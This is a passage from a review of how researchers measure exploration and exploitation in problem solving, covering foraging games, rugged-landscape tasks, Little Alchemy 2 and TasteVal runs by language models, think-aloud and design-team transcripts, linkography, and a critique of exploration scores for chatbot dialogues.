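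Players differed mostly in pace. Those with long exploration phases also had long exploitation phases (a correlation of 0.78 when measured in moves), so players ranged from those who found and dropped categories quickly to those who did both slowly. The share of time spent exploring may not show this difference at all, because it can be one half for both a quick player and a slow one.

The shape that began an exploitation phase was often ambiguous. Half of these shapes belonged to more than one category, compared with 15% of other saved shapes. One player made a shape that was almost a 4, then went on to make more obvious digits. Only 23% of the players who came across one of these shapes began exploiting there, so how long a player explores depends partly on what they notice.

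The game doesn't show which pace is best. Players chose their five most creative shapes at the end, but Hart and colleagues did not analyse those choices. In a separate group of 57 people, a combined score for the number and rarity of shapes correlated at 0.27 with the same kind of score on a test of unusual uses for objects. This is some evidence that the two tasks draw on a common ability, but little evidence of how any one player should divide their time.

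### Staying with a category in brainstorming

Brainstorming experiments suggest that leaving a category early can make ideas less original. In *Relative accessibility of domain knowledge and creativity*, Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2007) had participants think about one part of a topic before brainstorming about all of it. The participants then produced more ideas about that part, and those ideas were more original.

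One explanation is that the first ideas in any category are the ones everyone has. The clinic manager thinking about reminders starts with text messages and phone calls. The manager might think only after running out of these to ask patients to pick their own reminder, or to offer a missed slot to whoever lives nearest.

This changes when it is best to leave a category. Suppose the first five ideas about reminders take a minute each and have a 2% chance of being original, while the next five take two minutes each and have a 10% chance. If the manager always leaves a category after five ideas, they average 0.02 original ideas a minute. If they stay for all ten, they average 0.04. In the basic theorem, the slower pace of the second five would be a reason to leave, but here those ideas are five times as likely to be original, which more than makes up for the extra time.

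However, Rietzschel and colleagues changed what people had in mind and didn't tell anyone to stay with a category for longer. Some of the extra originality may have come from relevant knowledge being easier to recall. An original idea may also be useless to the clinic.

Nijstad, De Dreu and colleagues (2010) bring the two patterns together in *The dual pathway to creativity model*. They propose that people can reach creative ideas through flexibility, by moving among many categories, or through persistence, by working hard and systematically within a few. If an observer counts changes of category, flexible people have a high exploration share and persistent people a low one, but both can produce original ideas, so a low share is not by itself a sign of poor thinking. The observer would also need to check whether the ideas were still improving to tell productive persistence from being stuck.

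Persistence in this sense differs from the slow pace of some players in the creative foraging game, who spent longer both on each category and on looking for the next one. Hart and colleagues saw no sign of players who found categories quickly and then exploited them thoroughly.

### Rugged landscapes

In the creative foraging game, players decide what a shape is worth. If the experimenter assigns the values instead, researchers can tell whether someone has explored too much. Many experiments assign values with the NK model, which represents a solution as N features, each on or off. Each feature contributes a random amount between 0 and 1, which depends on its own setting and the settings of K other features. The value of the solution is the average of these contributions.

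If K is 0, each feature can be improved separately, so a person can find the best solution by changing one feature at a time and keeping the changes that help. When K is higher, changing one feature alters the value of others. At the clinic, text reminders may be worth more once patients can book online, while a new rota for the nurses may be worth less.

With ten features, there are 1,024 combinations. If K is 9, changing any feature redraws all ten contributions, so the value of one combination doesn't help predict the value of its neighbours, the ten combinations that differ from it by one feature. A combination is a local peak if it is better than all its neighbours. The chance of this is 1 in 11, so there are about 93 local peaks on average. Someone who accepts only single changes that help will stop at one of these, which is probably not the best. Researchers call such a problem a rugged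 landscape.

*Search on Rugged Landscapes* (Billinger, Stieglitz and Schumacher, 2014) turned this model into a laboratory task, later known as the alien game. *Managing exploration in organizations* (Richter, Janjic and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which participants make pictures for alien customers by switching ten symbols on or off, and learn after each attempt how much the customers would pay. The measure of exploration is search distance, the number of symbols that differ between two pictures. From any picture, participants can reach 10 others by changing one symbol, 45 by changing two, and 252 by changing five.

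Participants in the 2014 experiment had to find the single most valuable combination. They searched close to what they already had after a success, and gradually further away after failures. The difficulty of the landscape had no direct effect on how they searched, but it influenced how far they went by affecting how often they succeeded.

People who search this way explore and exploit in no fixed order, since they exploit early if they start with a lucky combination and explore late if they keep failing. The rule is easy to follow because they don't have to estimate the average for the surroundings or how much time remains. But a few failures are poor evidence that nothing nearby is better. Suppose 3 of the 10 possible single changes would improve a picture, and a participant tries changes at random without repeating any. The chance that the first two both fail is 7/10 × 6/9, or 47%. The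 chance that the first four all fail is still 17%.

Billinger and colleagues found that people gave up on nearby improvements too early, and concluded that they explored too much. On Yahosseini and Moussaïd's grids, by contrast, people tended to settle too soon. One reason may be that it was hard to return to a good square on the grids, whereas in the alien game people can restore an earlier picture by ticking the same boxes. Neither result supports a general claim that people explore too much or too little.

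Search distance is also an imperfect measure of exploration. When K is 9, the value of a picture that differs by one symbol is as unpredictable as that of one that differs by ten, so all untried pictures are equally exploratory in that sense. A long jump can also be based on what a person has learned. *Searching far away from the lamp-post* describes an experiment on a landscape with patterns that people could discover. As participants learned how the problem worked, they began to use that knowledge to choose some moves, while still making small changes and random jumps. The clinic manager might similarly change six things at once because one insight about routine checks suggests all six changes.

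Richter and colleagues used the alien game to study how a boss affects search. In four experiments, 444 participants played two games of 40 rounds, one with K = 2 and one with K = 9. They earned money for every round, so trying an unknown picture meant giving up the payment for the best one so far. In the main comparison, some participants regularly received feedback from a virtual manager, who also asked them to justify their choices. The feedback only repeated results they could already see.

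People with a manager searched for longer and further from their best picture. The same treatment from a colleague or a subordinate didn't have this effect, nor did requests for justification without feedback. Richter and colleagues suggest that people who can't show that their results are good try to show that they are working hard, and searching looks like hard work. If so, people do some of their exploring for the benefit of whoever is watching. The researchers add that whether the extra search helps depends on how complex the problem is and the resources searching takes. A clinic manager who reports to the health authority every week may present more new ideas than one who reports once a year, without being any closer to shortening the queue.

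### Combinations that open further combinations

On a rugged landscape, the value of a combination is its score. In the video game Little Alchemy 2, an element is also useful for making others. The player starts with water, fire, earth and air, and combines two elements at a time to make new ones. For example, two villages make a city. There are 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs, or 1.3%, produce anything.

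Franziska Brändle and colleagues (2023) studied 29,493 players in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*. Their idea was that players seek empowerment, which here means elements that open up many further combinations. An element such as "human" leads to 83 new elements, while "alien" leads to only one. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively*, give the formula for the empowerment value of combining A and B:

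E(A, B) = P(success) × Σ P(result is i) × E(i)

where the sum is over all possible results, and E(i) is the value of element i for making others. Suppose one pair has a 90% chance of working and would make an element that leads to 2 more, while another has a 30% chance and would make one that leads to 40. If E(i) is simply that number, the first pair is worth 1.8 and the second 12. A player who only wants one more element should choose the first pair, but a player with plenty of time should choose the second.

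Empowerment differs from the uncertainty bonus in bandit problems. Pan and colleagues measure a player's uncertainty about an element as √(log T / (t + 1)), where T is the number of attempts so far and t is how often the player has used that element. After 200 attempts, an element the player has never used scores 2.3, and one used 20 times scores 0.5. An unused "alien" therefore scores the same as an unused "human", but a player guided by empowerment would prefer "human", because a person can expect humans to build, farm and invent things.

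People's choices reflected both uncertainty and empowerment. The best mixture of the two changes during the game. At the start, all ten possible pairs work, so a player can do well by trying whatever is new. With 50 elements, there are 1,275 possible pairs and most fail, so guessing which elements will produce others matters more. A player may need to change the kind of exploration as well as the amount.

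The same reasoning applies to ideas for the clinic. Finding out which appointments are routine checks doesn't shorten the queue by itself, but it lets people think of having nurses do the checks, holding them on a separate day, or moving them to the local pharmacy. Judging that step only by its immediate effect would miss its usefulness. However, Little Alchemy 2 is less open-ended than it seems to a player, because its designers fixed every successful pair in advance and a longer list of elements is always better.

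### Language models in the same game

Pan and colleagues had four language models play the game in runs of 500 attempts. Before each attempt, the model received the rules, its current elements and a record of what it had tried.

| Player | Average number of elements |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

DeepSeek-R1, which like o1 reasons at length before answering, came close to the human level. The human figure covers each person's first 500 attempts, but 90% of people stopped sooner, and the average player made only about 159. The weaker models therefore did worse than people despite having more tries. Part of o1's lead may come from making more attempts.

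The researchers tested how well uncertainty and empowerment predicted which elements a player used. Empowerment had almost no influence on GPT-4o or the Llama models, but it influenced o1 more than it influenced people. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, led the weaker models to repeat themselves less and try more new pairs. This extra exploration helped only moderately. Most of the new pairs failed, and the influence of empowerment didn't change. Detailed advice on strategy didn't significantly improve GPT-4o's results.

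The title's claim that models "think too fast" comes from an analysis of what happens inside Llama 3.1 70B. The model processes its input through a series of layers, and the researchers found signals related to uncertainty and to the eventual choice in the first two. The signal most closely related to empowerment appeared only in layer 72. They suggest that the model in effect chooses before it has worked out what an element could lead to. This evidence is indirect, because a signal can correlate with a choice without producing it. Switching off the uncertainty signal made most of the model's moves invalid, so that test couldn't isolate the signal's role in exploration. In the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Pan and colleagues add that GPT-4o's written reasoning was quicker and less detailed than DeepSeek's, which repeatedly revisited past attempts.

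These results are now mainly of historical interest, since far more capable models have replaced all five. The game is also a questionable test of exploration for a language model, because players have published lists of successful pairs online and the model may have memorized some of them in training.

### Models and experts choosing experiments

More recently, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models and human experts choose experiments. It has eight AI research problems, such as selecting the best data for training a model, and the researchers keep the problems secret so that models can't have seen them. The model or expert describes an experiment in words, a separate AI system writes the code and runs it, and the model or expert uses the result to decide what to try next. Using the same coding system for everyone separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at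 programming.

Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one processor, or 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. They compared how much computing a model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the ratio is 2.

The best of the 20 models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, so it needed less than half as much computing as the best expert. The range of plausible values is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but entirely above 1. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The older o1, which had found four times as many elements as people in Little Alchemy 2, scored only 0.07 on TasteVal, so its skill at combining elements in a game evidently did not carry over to choosing experiments.

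Jaffe and Sherburn describe how the attempts in TasteVal differed, though TasteVal doesn't include an exploration share. Older models such as o1 often exploited too early, spending their remaining time adjusting the settings of the first solution that worked. Later models were better at using the whole budget. After 30 of the 40 hours, 21% of GPT-5's attempts still improved, compared with 43% for the more recent Fable 5.1.

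The researchers also classified 540 of the solutions that models submitted, along with the human ones. They used four categories:

- **Tuned:** an existing recipe with adjusted settings.
- **Composed:** a new combination of existing parts.
- **Modified:** a solution in which at least one existing part has a changed structure.
- **Invented:** a solution with at least one part that appears nowhere in the literature.

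Most attempts less than half as efficient as the expert's were tuned, and most of the more efficient ones were composed. Of the human solutions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Neither models nor people invented a solution, and a search through about 1,600 more experiments from the models' best attempts found no inventions either. So the most successful attempts generally put known parts together in new ways. This doesn't show that composing more would improve a weak attempt, since better models may both compose more and choose better experiments. The categories also describe the final product, so they don't show how someone searched for it. Someone could arrive at a composed solution after a wide search, or think of it in the first hour and spend the remaining time refining it.

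Human experts were still better at judging whether a result was more than chance. In the strongest human attempts, the expert began by measuring how much scores varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Repeating an experiment provides information about how good a solution is, but a measure of exploration based on novelty would not count it, because it yields no new solution. Without repetition, a researcher may spend days exploiting an improvement that was only luck.

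Thinking can also replace some trial and error. Jaffe and Sherburn made one version of Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments. It often predicted results and set conditions for stopping an experiment early, and it searched the literature more widely. Its efficiency was 1.38 times that of the ordinary version, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. A person or model that can predict an experiment's result has little reason to run it. The number of experiments is then a poor measure of exploration, because some of it happens beforehand.

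The problems in TasteVal have a clear score, which open-ended problems lack. For four of them, the researchers made a version that withheld the scoring method and gave no scores along the way. The efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither fall is statistically significant, and the experts did not attempt this version, so it isn't clear whether people's efficiency would have fallen as much. When nobody supplies a test, part of the exploration has to go into finding out what a good answer would be, and both models nearly always responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often built them from public data that matched its guess about what the score measured. Opus 4.5 mostly reused part of its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly.

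TasteVal also gives everyone the problem to solve, so it doesn't measure the choice of what to work on. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested something closer to that by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. The test has 92 pairs, chosen because experienced researchers had clear preferences about them. The model Fable 5 agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Because the test measures agreement with researchers' opinions, it can't show which proposals would have led to better research.

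## Transcripts of people solving problems aloud and together

A computer can log every move in a game of squares or symbols, but not what the player was considering between moves. People reveal some of this when they solve a problem aloud or with a partner. To turn their talk into data, researchers usually cut a recording into pieces, label each piece from a fixed list, and count the labels or plot them on a timeline. The results depend heavily on which labels the list includes.

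### Early commitment in mathematics

Alan Schoenfeld, who studies mathematics education, divided videotapes of people solving unfamiliar problems into episodes, each covering one large task or a group of closely related tasks. He classified each episode as reading, analysing, exploring, planning, implementing or verifying. Analysing means examining the problem in a structured way, while exploring is less structured.

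Schoenfeld's *Learning to think mathematically* (1992) describes a pair of students who read the problem, quickly chose an approach and pursued it for the full 20 minutes, despite clear signs that it was getting them nowhere. Afterwards they couldn't say how the approach would have helped. Roughly 60% of the attempts recorded on more than 100 tapes of high school and college students followed this pattern.

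The other timeline shows a mathematician working on a difficult two-part problem. The mathematician spent more than half the time trying to make sense of it, moved between analysing and exploring, and often commented aloud on how the work was going. One remark about not knowing where to start led to two minutes of analysis. The mathematician also came up with many bad ideas, but dropped them when they produced nothing. Most of the students could readily recall more of the necessary facts than the mathematician could, so better recall doesn't explain the difference. Experience might explain it, since a professional has seen many more approaches fail.

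Schoenfeld tried to teach students to monitor their work in this way. In a college course, students spent about a third of class time solving problems in small groups, while Schoenfeld went round asking what exactly they were doing, why, and how it would help. After the course, fewer than 20% of attempts followed the pattern of early commitment, and more attempts succeeded than before. One pair began with an unfounded assumption, noticed it a few minutes later, and then spent eight and a half minutes on complicated calculations. They gave those up too, still had time for a third approach, and soon found a solution.

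The change in behaviour is striking, but the questions may not explain all of it, because a term of practice may also have improved the students' mathematics in other ways. Before the course, most students kept at an approach long after it had stopped yielding anything, which in foraging terms is staying too long in a patch.

Rott (2013), in *Process Regulation in the Problem-Solving Processes of Fifth Graders*, applied Schoenfeld's method to German children aged 10 to 12, who worked in pairs. Rott classed an attempt as a "wild goose chase" if the children only explored, or only analysed and explored, not counting reading and activity unrelated to the task. Of 32 such attempts, 27 (84%) had little or no success, compared with 16 of the 56 others (29%).

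This link is strong, but success may have caused part of it. Children who find a solution can go on to verify it, and any attempt that includes verifying is not classified as a wild-goose chase. Rott also graded the two children in a pair separately, although they shared a conversation, so the 88 results are probably not all independent.

Rott left out ten further attempts at a problem that asked how many squares are on a chessboard. These children answered 64 in less than three minutes, overlooking the larger squares made up of smaller ones, which bring the total to 204. They had committed to one reading of the question before looking for an answer.

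Schoenfeld's labels can mislead anyone who wants to measure what share of a session was exploration. A pair who pursue one approach for 20 minutes without a plan can spend nearly all of that time in "exploring" episodes. A measure based on switches of approach would put their exploration share close to zero, because they tried only one. The first measure would support advising the pair to explore less, and the second would support advising them to explore more.

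### Widening and narrowing in design teams

Stempfle and Badke-Schaub (2002), in *Thinking in design teams*, studied a more open task than the mathematics problems, which had correct answers. Three teams of four to six engineering students in Darmstadt each had six hours to design a mechanical model of the sun's path across the sky, as seen from different places and in different seasons. The researchers divided everything the teams said into 4,743 statements, and two raters classified each one.

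Their theory has four basic operations. Generation and exploration widen the space of possibilities, while comparison and selection narrow it. In this theory, exploration means examining an idea in light of the goals. A team widens the space when it thinks of three mechanisms for moving a lamp and works out what each would involve. It then narrows the space by comparing their weights and choosing one.

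On average, the teams divided their talk as follows. The researchers give the other figures, and the 4% is what remains.

| Type of statement | Share of all talk |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers about solutions (analysis) | 46% |
| Judgements of solutions (evaluation) | 13% |
| New solution ideas, decisions and checks | About 4% |
| Clarifying goals | 7% |
| Organising the team's work | 30% |

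Exploration made up at most about 6% of the talk about solutions if only new ideas count, and at least 73% if analysis also counts on the grounds that it widens the space being searched. Much of the analysis consisted of working out the details of an idea already proposed, which is closer to exploitation in March's sense.

The shares for the whole day were nearly the same in all three teams, with an average correlation of 0.98, so they don't show how differently the teams worked. One team organised its work at the beginning, another halfway through and the third only near the end. The team that organised first then neglected the list of requirements, and its design was too heavy to build.

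The teams did differ in the order of their statements. Two teams usually judged a new idea as soon as someone proposed it, while the third usually asked and answered questions about it first. That team had deliberately used creativity techniques such as brainwriting, in which people write down ideas before the group discusses them.

Stempfle and Badke-Schaub argue that instant judgement saves time and works well for simple problems, but that on complex ones a team may reject an idea that a small change would have rescued, or adopt one that breaks a forgotten requirement. At the clinic, a doctor might reject the idea of phoning patients first because the receptionists have no time, before anyone asks whether a nurse could make the calls. In one of the student teams, a member kept bringing back an idea the others had dropped, and they accepted it after analysing it a fifth time.

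The argument is plausible, but the researchers did not measure whether ideas that a team analysed first led to better designs. With three teams, such a comparison would have shown little anyway.

### Links between ideas

Percentages also leave out how one idea leads to another. Gabriela Goldschmidt, a design researcher, developed linkography to record this. An analyst divides the work into small steps called moves, then decides whether each pair of moves is connected. Each connection is a forelink for the earlier move and a backlink for the later one.

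Linkography could be applied to the 80 minutes the clinic manager spent preparing a proposal for the staff meeting. One reasonable set of judgements gives nine links:

| Ten-minute step | Backlinks | Forelinks |
|---|---|---|
| Picks out appointments for online booking | 0 | 4 |
| Chooses text-message reminders | 1 | 0 |
| Phones the neighbouring clinic | 1 | 0 |
| Reads through last week's appointments | 1 | 1 |
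| Asks a new question and thinks of the nurses | 1 | 3 |
| Talks to two nurses | 1 | 1 |
| Drafts the nurses' rota | 2 | 0 |
| Adds a question to online booking | 2 | 0 |

Thinking of the nurses has three forelinks because three later steps depend on it. Adding the question to online booking has two backlinks because it joins the manager's two approaches. A count of switches would class both steps simply as exploration, but the links show that the first started a line of work and the second combined two.

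Over a whole session, the numbers of forelinks and backlinks are always equal because every link is counted once as a forelink and once as a backlink. Their ratio is therefore informative only for particular moves. Even then, early moves have more chances to gain forelinks because more moves come after them.

Goldschmidt treats forelinks as a sign of divergent thinking and backlinks as a sign of convergent thinking, and finds that designers shift between the two very often. If so, a single label for ten minutes of work may hide many shifts. Forelinks also show an idea's importance only in hindsight. When the manager first thought of the nurses, that step had no forelinks.

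In an analysis of idea-generation meetings, ideas that were better integrated with other ideas tended to be more creative. This doesn't show that making more connections improves ideas, because people may return more often to ideas they already think are good.

Coding the links by hand is slow. The most talkative of the three design teams made 2,877 statements, which form more than 4.1 million pairs. *Fuzzy Linkography* (2025) introduces an automatic method that estimates the strength of each link from how similar two moves are in meaning. This makes it practical to analyse large collections, including records of people generating ideas with AI. But similarity is an imperfect guide to influence. If two people make the same suggestion, their moves would appear strongly linked even if neither prompted the other. The method could also miss a real link, since an idea about nurses may have little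 in common with the list of last week's appointments that prompted it.

### Exploration in language and brain activity

Researchers can also measure exploration in a conversation by how far the speakers diverge from each other or from what they have already said. Speer, Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and colleagues (2024) did this with 60 pairs, half of them friends and half strangers, in *Hyperscanning shows friends explore and strangers converge in conversation*. The pairs took turns talking in response to prompts meant to bring them closer, while scanners recorded both people's brain activity at once (hyperscanning).

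As friends talked, their brain activity became less similar and they explored more diverse topics, while strangers' brain activity and language became more similar. The more a conversation between strangers resembled one between friends, the more the strangers enjoyed it.

Emily Falk, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *Good Conversations Don’t Require Everybody to Agree, Neuroscience Shows* that friends typically began more in sync than strangers did. Friends may have been able to explore because they already understood each other, so strangers who don't find common ground first might not benefit from exploring. The different starting points could also explain part of the contrast, since pairs who begin closely aligned have more room to move apart. Because these pairs had no problem to solve, the results concern enjoyment, not the quality of ideas.

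The follow-up study came closer to problem solving. In *Finding agreement*, Speer, Sened and colleagues (2026) had 60 pairs discuss air pollution and the cost of tuition, and told some pairs to seek a compromise and others to try to persuade each other. The pairs told to seek a compromise explored more during the conversation and agreed more at the end. Pairs who explored more also tended to agree more.

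The researchers measured exploration in two ways:

- **Divergence** is the distance between the two partners at a given point in the conversation.
- **Novelty** is how much new ground a turn covers.

A conversation can have high novelty and low divergence, as when the clinic manager and a nurse move together from online booking to rotas and then to pharmacies. The reverse happens when the manager keeps talking about booking while the nurse keeps talking about rotas. In the follow-up study, the correlation between the two measures was only about 0.2.

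Novelty in brain activity and in language predicted agreement, but divergence did not. The 2024 study had used divergence as evidence that friends were exploring, so its result and the later one concern different kinds of exploration. Pairs who agreed more before the conversation tended to diverge more in brain activity, which fits the idea that common ground makes it easier to diverge.

The measures also did not track proposed solutions directly. For the language measure, a program scored the mental state suggested by each word for rationality, social importance and positivity. A pair could therefore score high on novelty by moving from calm reasoning to complaints about student debt, without suggesting anything new to do about tuition. The topic measure comes closer to capturing the exploration of ideas, but its link with agreement was weaker and could have been due to chance.

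Speer and colleagues conclude that exploration mediated the effect of the instructions, meaning that seeking a compromise led pairs to explore more, which led to more agreement. (Their preprint, *Finding Agreement*, had said "entirely mediated".) The evidence for the effect of the instructions is strong because the researchers controlled them. The evidence for the role of exploration is weaker because they only observed it, and pairs who find that they agree may then feel freer to explore. The link between exploration and agreement still held after the researchers accounted for the instructions, so it isn't just a difference between the two groups.

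Agreement is useful when people are solving an open-ended problem, but they can agree on a bad solution. A clinic's staff, for example, may all agree on online booking because nobody has mentioned that half the patients never use the internet.

### Who keeps track of the search

The mathematician's comments about being stuck were decisions about how to continue, not new ideas or work on an old one. Psychologists call such decisions metacognitive regulation. In *Bridging Talk and Thought*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) propose a coding scheme that records them separately from the content of the talk.

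The lower layer of the scheme labels each utterance by its function. Seven labels cover talk about the task, such as questions, suggestions and disagreements. Three cover social remarks, such as praise and apologies, and one covers anything off the task.

The upper layer records seven processes of regulation: understanding the task, planning, setting goals, monitoring progress, using strategies, carrying out the task and reflecting. It also records who is regulating whom. In self-regulation, people manage their own part of the work ("I'll track our progress on paper"). In co-regulation, one person prompts or guides another, and in socially shared regulation, the group manages its work together, often using "we".

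Suppose a nurse in the clinic's meeting asks, "Are we still trying to shorten the wait, or just to fill the diary?" The lower layer records this as a question, and the upper layer can record that the nurse is monitoring the work for the whole group. An exploration share would not show this monitoring, though the question could change the direction of the search more than any new suggestion.

Liu and colleagues tried the scheme on nine sets of dialogues, six between people and three between people and AI systems. The tasks included ranking items for winter survival, building in Minecraft and planning a trip. Three annotators coded 20 samples from each set. Their agreement ranged from 0.72 to 0.85, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The researchers then used GPT-4o to label dialogues at scale, and its agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.69 to 0.75.

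How partners divided regulation depended on the task. When pairs assigned reviewers to papers, partners regulated the work about equally. In Minecraft and itinerary planning, one partner did more of the planning and goal setting while the other mostly responded. In the conversations with AI systems, people did most of the self-regulation, and the AI systems' contributions were mainly co-regulated or shared. Liu and colleagues interpret this to mean that the assistants reacted to people and rarely took the initiative.

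That interpretation may be right, but wording could account for some of the difference. The scheme uses "I" as a marker of self-regulation, and "you" and "we" as markers of the other two kinds of regulation. An assistant that writes "we could start with the flights" may just be friendly, without sharing responsibility for the plan.

Liu and colleagues also call metacognitive regulation essential for identifying deeper collaboration. They base this on the conversations with AI systems, where speakers' roles formed clear clusters when the analysis included regulation and became mixed when it did not. Regulation therefore helps to tell roles apart. The researchers did not compare it with how well the pairs solved their problems, so the finding doesn't show that sharing regulation equally leads to better results.

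The scheme also can't produce an exploration share without further coding. "Suggestion" covers new ideas of any kind, from rewording a reminder to moving routine checks to a pharmacy. "Using strategies" covers both proposing solutions and choosing among them. The scheme does add a way to count how often people stop to consider whether they should continue, the habit Schoenfeld tried to teach.

### Discussing the problem before proposing solutions

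One piece of advice is for groups to discuss a problem thoroughly before anyone proposes a solution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, popularized it in a 2007 post, *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions*. He took it from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who credited Norman Maier, a psychologist known for experiments on group problem solving.

In Maier's experiment, as Dawes describes it, participants played three assembly-line workers and their foreman. The workers rotated among three jobs, mainly because the most able one wanted to avoid boredom. An efficiency expert had calculated that output would rise by 20% if each worker stayed at the job that suited their ability. Maier told some groups to discuss the problem thoroughly before suggesting any solutions. Groups without this instruction immediately began arguing about productivity and boredom. Groups with it were much more likely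 to find a compromise, in which the two more able workers kept swapping jobs and the least able one stayed at the easiest. This would still raise output by 19%.

The experiment is good evidence that the advice can work, but the problem suits it particularly well. The expert's recommendation makes the problem look like a choice between two options, and people can see the better third option once they ask what each worker wants. The role-play also gives them all the relevant facts, including the effect on output, whereas the clinic's staff would have to find out what patients want and guess what each change would achieve.

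Another of Maier's experiments, with L. Richard Hoffman in 1960, suggests that proposing a solution early need not do lasting harm. After groups had solved a problem, the researchers asked them for a second solution, which tended to be better than the first. Part of the danger therefore seems to be stopping at the first acceptable solution. Asking for another is also easier than stopping people from mentioning ideas they already have.

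The transcripts support delaying judgement or commitment more than delaying proposals. The design team that used brainwriting produced ideas freely and delayed only its judgements. Schoenfeld's students still rushed into bad approaches after the course, but they succeeded more often once they had learned to abandon them.

With an open-ended problem, a strict ban on proposals may keep a group from finding the information it needs. The clinic manager, like the designers in Dorst and Cross's study, came to see the problem differently only after starting work on a solution.

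## Chatbot dialogues scored for exploration

Conversations with chatbots leave a complete written record, so researchers can study them without using cameras or scanners or asking people to think aloud. But the record leaves out anything that happens outside the chat, such as a ten-minute talk the clinic manager has with a nurse between two prompts. Chatbots also make some kinds of exploration very easy. The manager can get twenty more suggestions by typing three words, so the number of requests for new ideas may be a poor measure of how hard the manager is looking for one.

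### Exploration crossed with engagement

Holstein and colleagues wanted to distinguish conversations in which a chatbot helps people think about an open-ended task from those in which it replaces their thinking. They classify what the person does as exploration, such as challenging assumptions, or exploitation, such as checking a chosen solution. They also classify the person's engagement as constructive, when the person judges the chatbot's answers and connects them with their own knowledge, or detrimental, when they accept the answers passively. Together these classifications give four patterns, shown here with examples from the clinic.

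| Pattern | What the person does | What the clinic manager might type |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive exploration | Looks for new possibilities and weighs them | "Nearly half our appointments are routine checks. Who else could do them?" |
| Constructive exploitation | Develops one solution while questioning it | "Many of our patients have no smartphone. Would text reminders still work?" |
| Detrimental exploration | Collects suggestions without considering any | "Twenty more ideas." |
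| Detrimental exploitation | Lets the chatbot develop a solution and accepts it unexamined | "Write the whole booking plan." |

Holstein and colleagues consider detrimental exploitation the most worrying pattern, because it may lead to poor solutions and weaken people's abilities over time. They also suggest that chatbots push people towards exploitation, because a fluent answer looks finished. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and a list of twenty ideas could just as easily lead someone into aimless exploration.

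The dialogues are scored for three signs of constructive engagement: follow-up questions that build on the previous answer, references to the person's own situation, and criticism of what the chatbot suggests. These signs appear in the record only if the person types them. A manager who asks for a booking plan, prints it and spends an hour correcting it by hand would look passive. So would a manager who sensibly leaves the wording of a reminder to the chatbot to spend the time talking to nurses.

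The exploration score is the share of segments in which the person explores, with a new segment starting whenever the person switches between exploration and exploitation. It runs from 0, when the person only exploits, to 1, when the person only explores. The engagement score is the share of segments that are constructive, and also runs from 0 to 1.

### The seven-prompt dialogue

Holstein and colleagues illustrate the method with a conversation about building an AI tool for market analysis. They constructed the conversation to resemble a real one and to include different patterns, then had GPT-4o label the prompts using their definitions.

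The user begins by asking what difficulties small and medium-sized businesses have with market data, then asks about particular industries. GPT-4o labelled this constructive exploration. The user then asks how to design a freemium model, in which the basic version is free and customers pay for extras. This is constructive exploitation. Next, the user demands to be told the best pricing strategy and tells the chatbot to implement a testing strategy. GPT-4o labelled both requests detrimental exploitation. Finally, the user returns to constructive exploration by asking about ways to attract customers.

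Four of the seven prompts (57%) are exploratory, and five (71%) are constructive. According to the paper, the relatively balanced share of exploratory prompts "suggests a healthy dynamic" between finding new possibilities and deepening particular solutions.

Nothing in the example supports the word "healthy". It had no real user, no finished business plan to judge and no second dialogue with a different share to compare. The paper gives no reason why a share near 50% should be better than 20% or 80%. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to test whether the method is reliable and valid, and whether the patterns are related to the quality of the result.

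With only seven prompts, changing one label moves the exploration share by 14 percentage points. The question about attracting customers could reasonably have either label, since it opens a new topic but also develops the same product. If it were the only prompt in the final stretch and were labeled exploitation, the share would be 43%.

A much worse conversation can also have the same share. Suppose the clinic manager types "more ideas" four times, reads none of the answers, and then asks the chatbot three times to finish whichever plan it picks as best. The exploration share is still 57%, but none of the prompts is constructive. So by the framework's definitions, we can't call an exploration share healthy without knowing how the person explored. Engagement may well matter more than the share, though the example doesn't test that either.

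### How the unit changes the score

The 57% is the share of prompts that are exploration. Under the paper's segment rule, the user explores, exploits and explores again, so two of the three segments are exploration. The three exploitation prompts form a single segment even though one is constructive and two are detrimental, and the rule provides no way to classify a segment with mixed engagement. An observer could avoid this by also starting a new segment whenever engagement changes, but that would lower the exploration share.

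| What the observer counts | Exploration share | Constructive share |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 4 of 7 (57%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| Segments, divided when the person switches between exploration and exploitation | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 3 or 3 of 3 |
| Segments, divided when either exploration or engagement changes | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

The segment rule has a more serious problem. Because a new segment begins only when the person switches modes, exploration and exploitation segments always alternate. With an even number of segments, the exploration share is exactly 50%. With an odd number n, it is

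(n + 1)/2n or (n − 1)/2n

depending on whether the dialogue begins and ends with exploration or with exploitation. For three segments these are 67% and 33%, for seven they are 57% and 43%, and for 21 they are 52% and 48%. Any dialogue with many switches therefore looks balanced. Forty exploratory prompts followed by one request to develop an idea score 50%, and so does one exploratory prompt followed by forty requests to develop it.

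Unless a dialogue stays in one mode throughout, its score depends only on the number of segments and the modes in which it starts and ends. The number and length of segments would be more informative, because they would distinguish someone who changes direction every few minutes from someone who works on one idea all afternoon, much as they distinguished quick from slow players in the creative foraging game.

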